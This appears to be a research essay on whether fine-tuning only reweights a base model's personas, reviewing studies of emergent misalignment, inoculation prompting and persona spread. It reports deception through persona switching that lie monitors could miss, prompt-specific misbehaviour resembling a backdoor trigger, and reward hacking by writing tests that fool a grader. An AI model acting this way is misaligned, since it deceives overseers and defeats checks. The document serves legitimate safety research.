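Marks and colleagues also describe a view on which fine-tuning adds a mechanism, which they call a router, for choosing which persona speaks. In their example, a base model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might play Alice for most questions and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole would be deceptive even though neither persona would be lying.

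Every answer from such a model comes from an existing persona, so the model is still a mixture, with weights that vary by question. But its behaviour could serve a goal that none of its personas has. For example, a router trained to keep users talking might try different personas until it found one that a particular user liked. Testing each answer separately against the hull would not detect this, because the new behaviour would be in the pattern of switching between personas.

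Marks and colleagues do not include the router among their three explanations for the coin flip, and it would do little to explain the result, since switching between personas that all expect a fair coin would still produce fair flips. In the discussion of their post, they said that a simple router and a shoggoth are points on a spectrum, with more sophisticated routers in between. One reader suggested training a detector on cases where the Assistant lies and checking whether it also responds when a router deceives by switching personas. If it did not, developers who monitor a model for signs of lying could miss this kind of deception.

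### The Assistant Axis

The main differences among a model's personas seem to exist before fine-tuning. For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers had three instruction-tuned models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each role's activations over up to 1,200 answers. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among these averages. In all three models, the direction along which roles differed most ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as analyst and reviewer. The models' default Assistant was close to the analyst and reviewer end.

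The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the roles, and it points in much the same direction. When the researchers ran the same answers through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, they found nearly identical main directions. This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in similar ways when it reads their words, but not that it would play them in the same way, because the instruction-tuned model wrote the answers.

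In a second experiment, the researchers took the axis from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, added it to the activations of the base versions, and had the base models complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Fine-tuning seems to have built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters. The researchers suggest that associations such as being an AI came later.

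The Assistant's position is also roughly what we would expect from selection. It was close to one edge of the prompted roles' range on the main direction and well inside the range on the next nine. But the Assistant could be within range on each direction separately and still be outside the hull. The roles also came from prompting the instruction-tuned models, so the comparison is weak evidence about which behaviours prompts can bring out of a base model.

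### Features that appear after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning only reweighted existing personas, a fine-tuned model should need few new internal features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) looks for new features with a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has one vector in the base model and another in the fine-tuned model. If the base model's vector is close to zero, the feature seems to be specific to the fine-tuned model.

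An earlier version of the method labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, but about two-thirds of them were also present in the base model. With an improved training method, only 134 of 73,728 features (about 0.2 per cent) were specific to the chat model. Many of these concerned refusals, false statements by users or questions about the model's own feelings. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much more weakly to "When are people scared?" About 40 per cent of the 134 were active mainly on the markers that separate the turns of a chat. The improved method found no new features in a chat model given further training on medical text, or in a reasoning model given further reinforcement learning.

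A small number of features can still have a large effect on behaviour. Minder and colleagues added the 1,588 features most specific to the chat model, about 2 per cent of the dictionary, to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. This halved the divergence from the chat model's own predictions near the start of an answer. The dictionary also missed much of what fine-tuning had changed, since about 40 per cent of the divergence over full answers remained even with every feature included.

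The true number of new features could be higher or lower than 134. Minder and colleagues can't tell a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that has started responding to different text, so some of those they counted may not be new. They also looked only at the middle layer of fairly small models. Marks and colleagues add that features learned during fine-tuning may be harder to interpret than older ones, in which case researchers would tend to overlook them. They are also unsure whether the new features extend the Assistant persona or were learned from scratch. A feature that marks the end of a user's message is probably more like knowledge of a file format than part of a character, but one that responds to questions about the model's own fears could well be part of a persona that the base model did not have.

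## What this implies for reading fine-tuning as hypothesis selection

If fine-tuning only changes how much weight each of a fixed set of personas gets, the fine-tuned model must be a mixture of those personas. But some fine-tuned models behave in ways that no mixture of their base model's personas could match, so fine-tuning must do more than select among fixed personas. Anyone who wants to keep the selection account has to reject one of these premises or define "persona" more carefully.

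### How secure the premises are

Selecting among hypotheses by changing their probabilities produces a mixture, because the model's prediction is then an average weighted by those probabilities. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers for which this holds exactly in the ideal case. Each sequence is generated from a hidden task drawn at random, such as a coin with a particular bias. A transformer that predicts these sequences as well as possible has to average over the tasks, weighting each by its probability given the sequence so far. Trained transformers only approximate this ideal, and web text does not come from a known list of hidden tasks. The result also concerns prompts, so extending it to fine-tuning requires assuming that a weight update has the same effect as more text in the prompt.

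The premise that some fine-tuned behaviour lies outside any mixture of the base model's personas is safe for skills and formats, such as the syntax for calling software tools, but the evidence is thinner for dispositions. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B accepted all harmful requests after being fine-tuned to do so, while the original model accepted 76.1 per cent when given a malicious system prompt. But the comparison used only one prompt, on a model already trained to refuse, and a thorough search might have found a prompt that reached 100 per cent. Most comparisons of dispositions lack a thorough prompt search, a true base model or both.

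The argument therefore refutes the claim that fine-tuning only ever selects hypotheses, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that changes of character are selection.

### A continuum of personas

One reply is that the base model contains far more characters than anyone has elicited by prompting. *The Assistant Axis* gives this some support, because it found that a model's distance from its default Assistant is a matter of degree.

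Suppose the base model contains an author for every rate of rudeness from 0 to 100 per cent, with most of the weight on polite ones, so that the average is 10 per cent. Under one standard choice of weights (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9), n rude examples raise the average to

(1 + n) / (10 + n)

A prompt that carried as much evidence as 26 examples would make this model rude 75 per cent of the time, while fine-tuning on 6,000 examples would make it rude 99.9 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned model would be rude more often than the prompted one, but it would still be a mixture of the base model's personas.

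This explains why a trait can grow smoothly past the level the best known prompt produces. But it also removes any upper limit on the trait, because a model with an author for every rate can reach any rate. The account becomes testable again if it specifies how much weight each author had at the start. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues similarly suggested asking how many bits of evidence it would take to raise the probability the model assigns to a hypothesis to a given level.

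The mathematics of mixtures supplies a test. If author k starts with weight w, the base model gives any text y at least w times the probability that the author gives it. In bits,

log₂ pₖ(y) − log₂ p(y) ≤ log₂(1/w)

For a weight of one in a billion, the right-hand side is about 30 bits, however long the text is. Suppose fine-tuning has put nearly all the weight on this author. An experimenter could have the fine-tuned model write 300 replies, add them one by one to the base model's prompt, and compare how well the two models predict each reply. The base model's total disadvantage should stay below 30 bits, or 0.1 bits per reply on average, and its disadvantage on each new reply should shrink to almost nothing. If the base model still did several bits worse on every reply after hundreds of them, the author was probably not among its characters, though the model might instead make poor use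 of long prompts. The experimenter could check for that with characters the model is known to contain.

### Traits that combine

Perhaps the model keeps track of separate traits instead of whole people. An author is then a combination of settings, and each setting multiplies the probability of an answer by its own factor. With rudeness at level a and honesty at level b,

p(y | a, b) ∝ p₀(y) · fₐ(y) · g_b(y)

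where p₀ is a neutral author. Ten traits with five levels each give nearly ten million authors, most of whom appear in no document. The hypocrite who gives harmful advice and claims to be safe would need no special place in the training data, because the model could set the two traits independently. An answer favoured by two traits can also be more common than either trait alone would make it, as with the mocking joke that both the critic and the comedian like.

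If the model is unsure of the settings, it still averages over the combinations, so under this reply fine-tuned models stay inside the hull of the base model's own personas. The reply implies that this hull is much larger than prompts for one trait at a time would suggest.

Almost any distribution can be split into factors after the fact, so the factors have to be estimated without using the fine-tuned model. An experimenter could estimate the rudeness factor from prompts that ask only for rudeness and the honesty factor from prompts that ask only for honesty, then compare their product with the output of a model fine-tuned on both traits. A large mismatch would be evidence against this defence, especially if the product did match the output from a prompt asking for both traits.

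### Weights that depend on the question

The strict view already allows a question to shift the personas' weights, which could explain models that misbehave only in response to certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

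If the weights could vary freely, this defence could explain any pattern of behaviour across questions, as long as some persona showed the behaviour on each one. But Bayes' rule does not let them vary freely. For question x, the odds between personas i and j are

wᵢ pᵢ(x) / wⱼ pⱼ(x)

where pᵢ(x) is the probability that the question comes up in a text involving persona i. Selection changes only wᵢ and wⱼ, so it has to multiply these odds by the same factor on every question. If the general villain was equally improbable on both kinds of trip before training, it must be equally probable on both afterwards. The fish result therefore needs either a villain who was already much more at home in conversations about fishing or a separate persona who is malicious only about the sea.

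An experimenter could measure this factor directly by recording a villain's odds on many questions before and after fine-tuning. Those odds are normally too low to measure before training, so she would take both measurements with a prompt that makes the villain fairly common. If the factor differed widely between questions, the defender would have to add narrower personas, and each addition would weaken the theory's predictions about new questions.

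### Selection followed by refinement

Training might first select a persona, because that is an easy way to fit the data, and then alter it. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to different purposes in different vertebrates. In the discussion of their post, one reader expected heavy reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant without replacing it. Someone asked in reply whether the result would descend from the Assistant but look less and less like any persona in the pre-training data. Marks and colleagues think much heavier post-training could make models less persona-like, although they did not have the impression that this happened during 2025.

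This is the most plausible defence, since it explains both the sudden appearance of a recognisable character and trait scores above those of any prompt. But unless its proponents say where selection stops, it is compatible with every possible result. A testable version would predict that early checkpoints of a training run match some promptable persona and only later ones leave the hull. A model that left the hull in its first training steps, or that reached its final behaviour without resembling any known persona on the way, would be evidence against it.

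### Why gradient descent need not follow Bayes' rule

Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that makes the training answer more probable, whereas Bayes' rule changes only the weights of hypotheses. We can see the difference by applying both to the polite and blunt authors from the earlier example.

Let rₖ be the probability that persona k wrote the training answer, and let each weight wₖ be proportional to the exponential of an adjustable number aₖ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds

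η(rₖ − wₖ)

to aₖ. It also moves the persona's own parameters towards the training answer, by an amount proportional to η · rₖ. The author most likely to have written a rude reply gains weight and becomes ruder as well. Bayes' rule would add log pₖ(y) to aₖ and leave the author unchanged. The table shows the result when η is 1 and the model stores each author's rudeness as log-odds.

| Rude examples | Bayes' rule, model's rudeness (%) | Gradient descent, model's rudeness (%) | Gradient descent, blunt author's rudeness (%) |
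|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 60 |
| 1 | 36 | 20 | 65 |
| 2 | 57 | 36 | 71 |
| 3 | 59.7 | 52 | 76 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 63 | 80 |

Gradient descent starts more slowly here but passes the 60 per cent ceiling at the fourth example. In a real network the personas share most of their parameters, so changing one persona is likely to affect the others.

The learning rate determines how much each example counts, and a Bayesian has no such setting. Repetition also matters, because every pass through the data moves the parameters again, while a Bayesian gets no new evidence from seeing the same example twice. Dubiński and colleagues, for instance, made seven passes through a dataset with only 90 answers in character as Hitler. The capacity of the update matters too, as the experiments with adapters of different rank showed.

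#### Testing the order of the data

In Bayes' rule the order of the evidence does not matter, because the likelihoods multiply to the same product in any order. Two experiments by Dubiński and colleagues amount to a test of whether this holds for fine-tuning. In one, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations. When 20 per cent of the data was insecure code, 22.3 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned under a system prompt that asked for a Python string. In the other, they trained GPT-4o on the 6,000 insecure examples alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Insecure code made up more than a third of this data, yet only 0.41 per cent of answers were misaligned under the same system prompt.

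The second model saw at least as much insecure code, with fewer helpful conversations for each insecure example, so on the strict view it should have been at least as misaligned as the first. The later training evidently counted for more. A defender of the strict view could treat recent examples as stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on the training method and has to be measured.

If fine-tuning selects among hypotheses, more evidence for a hypothesis should not make it less probable. In the mixing experiments, average misalignment rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions, including one that offered the model a single wish, it peaked and then fell. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because there were six training runs at each of three mixtures. A mixture of several personas could still behave this way if further insecure code favoured a villain who gives harmless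 answers to the wish question over one who gives harmful answers.

#### Training a model on its own answers

Bayes' rule also implies that a model learns nothing, on average, from text sampled from its own predictions. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write wrong answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that requested them, then fine-tuned it on those answers under the same prompt. The prompt also included an instruction to handle everything except trivia truthfully and helpfully, so the model's answers to unrelated questions were presumably almost all aligned before training. After training, 11.6 per cent of them were misaligned when the prompt was in place, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on wrong answers written by Qwen3-32B.

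The training answers were not quite a random sample of the model's own, because the researchers had discarded refusals, answers that hinted at being wrong on purpose, and every answer containing a word that began with "a". The missing words seem unlikely to be evidence of malice, though the removal of the hints might be. The comparison between the two sources of answers does fit Bayes' rule, since surprising text should change a model more. In further tests on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, misalignment under such prompts was greater when the model assigned its training data a lower probability.

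### Which traits change and by how much

A selection account can be wrong about how far traits change even when it is right about which ones change together. Marks and colleagues cite a model that Betley and colleagues trained to use archaic bird names. The trained model answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming for instance that the United States had 38 states. The persona account predicts the direction of this change, because people who used those names lived in that century. One critic thought the account could have explained the opposite of most results just as easily, but conceded that this was harder for the bird names. The account doesn't predict how many bird names the training needs, or how often the trained model should get the number of states wrong.

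#### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting tests the direction of change. Developers add a prompt asking for an unwanted trait to the training data, then remove it when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on capitalised Spanish answers to mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals often but almost always answered new questions in English. An instruction to capitalise had the opposite effect.

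The same method reduces emergent misalignment. The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated it in models trained on insecure code, on cheating at tasks and on unpopular tastes in art and music, though they still learned the narrow behaviour. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the prompt changing what the training data is evidence of. Similarly, praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting rather than bullying. In Bayesian terms, suppose a malicious programmer inserts an unrequested vulnerability half the time and an ordinary assistant does so 1 per cent of the time. Each unrequested vulnerability then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. If the prompt asks for bad behaviour and both would comply, the odds don't change.

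A comparison of two prompts supports this reading. A prompt that described the model as writing code but did not mention errors gave no protection, while a similar prompt that mentioned subtle errors gave some. The Spanish experiment also fits the idea that models learn about separate traits, although the traits were not fully independent, because inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn capitals less well.

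The size of the effect is harder to predict. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then used "You are Alice" and "You are Bob" as inoculation prompts. The Bob prompt worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but the Alice prompt worked much less well than an instruction to capitalise. Small changes in wording also affected the results, with prompts that mentioned malice protecting better than prompts that mentioned only evil.

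Tan and colleagues suggest a mechanism that needs no personas. A prompt that requests a trait makes the training answers less surprising, which puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a mathematical model in which only a fraction k of what a model learns under the training prompt carries over to ordinary use. Suppose a trait appears in 10 per cent of ordinary answers, training raises it to 100 per cent under the training prompt, and k is 0.5. If the prompt initially produces the trait 10 per cent of the time, training adds 90 points under the prompt and 45 in ordinary use. If the prompt initially produces it 90 per cent of the time, training adds only 10 points under the prompt and 5 in ordinary use. Prompts that elicit the unwanted trait more strongly should therefore protect better,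 but predicting the size of the effect requires measuring k first.

#### Triggers that resemble the inoculation prompt

Inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler answers, using the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as inoculation. A model trained without this prompt called itself Hitler 31 per cent of the time when the question had the same formatting as the training data. The inoculated model almost never did so without a system prompt at test time, but did so close to 100 per cent of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored.

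A character who does as the prompt says would explain all of this, but not why the model also often called itself Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. An instruction with the opposite meaning should have been evidence against the persona. The model seems to have tied the behaviour partly to the wording of the prompt. Results varied greatly between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, the persona appeared only when the wording was very similar to that prompt's.

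*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a remedy called stratified inoculation prompting. Training examples that show the unwanted trait get the usual inoculation prompt. Clean examples get varied prompts, including neutral ones, irrelevant statements and negations of the inoculation prompt. This narrows the range of prompts that trigger the trait. A model that already treated the inoculation prompt simply as an instruction to obey should not have needed training examples to learn what the negation means.

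### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a shared default persona, which influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training in a context close to the default should change the shared persona and so affect behaviour widely, while the effects of training in a distant context should stay local.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, sycophancy and reward hacking (here, writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones). They used 15 system prompts for each behaviour and trained a separate model for each prompt, making 120 models in total. A model's narrowness is the rate of the behaviour under its training prompt minus the average rate under other prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt shifted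 the model's activations on ordinary web text, compared with no system prompt. Larger shifts correlated with greater narrowness, at 0.72 on average for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

To test whether distance causes narrowness, they first used 8,000 web texts to train the model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. They then taught it each behaviour under the same mentor prompt. For comparison, they matched the mentor to an amnesiac character and, as a control, matched two prompts unrelated to the mentor. The last three columns show narrowness in percentage points.

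| First stage of training | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor matched to amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Two unrelated prompts matched | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

All three behaviours changed in the predicted direction, but by very different amounts. Nearly the same change in distance removed all the narrowness for reward hacking and about a sixth of it for goblins. The control also lowered narrowness for sycophancy by 9 points while hardly changing the distance, so part of that drop must have another cause. Zhao and colleagues say that distance predicts which contexts will be narrower than others but is not a calibrated estimate of spread.

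Selection is consistent with much of this. If the mentor prompt brings out the default persona, evidence gathered under that prompt is evidence about the default persona. But a shared component that affects every role is hard to reconcile with personas whose behaviour is fixed, because changing that component changes every persona at once. Such a component fits better with traits that combine, or with refinement.

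Zhao and colleagues also limited the spread of a trained behaviour to other prompts by penalising changes to the model's answers when there is no system prompt. They trained Qwen to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent of answers. Adding samples of the original model's ordinary answers to the training data cut them to 4.0 per cent. A Bayesian would expect these samples to help, because they are evidence that the default Assistant doesn't talk about goblins.

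Reinforcement learning gave a less favourable result for the selection account. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen on programming problems with a grader that the model could fool by writing its own test. After ordinary training, the model cheated in 49.8 per cent of answers under the training prompt, and the penalty cut this to 0.2 per cent. After training with an inoculation prompt that encouraged cheating, the model still cheated in 42.7 per cent of answers when tested without that encouragement. If the prompt had fully explained the cheating, most of it should have stopped. The rates varied a lot between runs, and the experiment measured cheating itself, whereas the case for inoculation rests mainly on preventing broader misalignment.

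### Predicting how far a trait spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity in the magnitudes. They fine-tuned five models from four families to be unsafe or sycophantic on one subject, varying the amount of data, the learning rate, the number of passes and other settings. They then compared each model's rate of the behaviour on the training subject, p_in, with its rate on another subject, p_out. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a line

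Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹, the probit function, converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 98 per cent becomes 2. For the 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, the line explained at least 90 per cent of the variation. When the researchers fitted it to four models and predicted the fifth, the median share explained was 67 per cent for unsafe answers and 94 per cent for sycophancy.

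If fine-tuning only selects between two fixed personas, the rates of unsafe answers in two domains should move along a straight line in ordinary percentages as the weight on one persona rises. Suppose the Assistant gives unsafe answers 1 per cent of the time on both medicine and home repairs, and a villain gives them 95 per cent of the time on medicine and 60 per cent on repairs. When the medical rate of the mixture is 50 per cent, its repair rate is 32 per cent. A straight line on a probit scale through the same endpoints gives 21 per cent. Fitting both shapes to the same models would directly test the two-persona account.

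A probit line would arise if training increased the strength s of one shared trait, and an answer became unsafe whenever the strength plus some random noise passed a threshold. The rate on subject d would be

p_d = Φ(g_d · s − t_d)

where g_d is the subject's sensitivity to the trait and t_d its threshold. The slope β is then the ratio of the two sensitivities. A continuum of personas could produce the same line if training moved the weight steadily towards more unsafe ones. Either way, what training changes looks more like the setting of a dial than a choice between two characters.

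The slope depends on which layers the training changes. For the same rate of unsafe behaviour on the training subject, the behaviour spread less when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. In OLMo-3-7B, the slope from medicine to extreme sports was 1.15 for the first layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the last layers. The last layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons between individual models and subjects. Sycophancy, however, spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. The choice of layers doesn't change the evidence in the training data, so Bayes' rule doesn't explain the difference.

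Adapter rank, by contrast, hardly changed the slope in Qwen2.5-14B. This need not conflict with the finding that rank strongly affected misalignment from insecure code in a larger Qwen model, because rank could change how far a model moves along a line without changing its slope.

For a new model, one measurement on the training subject gives a useful forecast for subjects where researchers have already fitted the line, but the forecast can be badly wrong for individual models. The slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16 for OLMo and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four models. Selection helps explain why unsafe medical advice should lead to unsafe advice on repairs, but researchers had to measure the slopes.

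### What prompting a base model can rule out

Developers often red-team a model before release, which means searching for prompts that make it misbehave. A clean result doesn't bound what the model will do after someone fine-tunes it. As Baker and colleagues point out, there are too many prompts to search exhaustively, so developers may miss the worst one. Even a perfect search would bound only mixtures of the behaviours it found, and fine-tuning can change those behaviours.

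Safeguards tested on the original model can also fail after fine-tuning. With a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests, the original Qwen3-4B accepted none of them. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it to accept such requests, it accepted 26.2 per cent under the same prompt.

A prompt that does produce harmful behaviour still shows that the model is capable of it and that fine-tuning may need little data to make it common. To find out what fine-tuning can do beyond this, testers have to fine-tune copies of the model with more than one training method. They should then test each copy with prompts that resemble its training data, since the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes looked harmless unless the prompt mentioned the sea.
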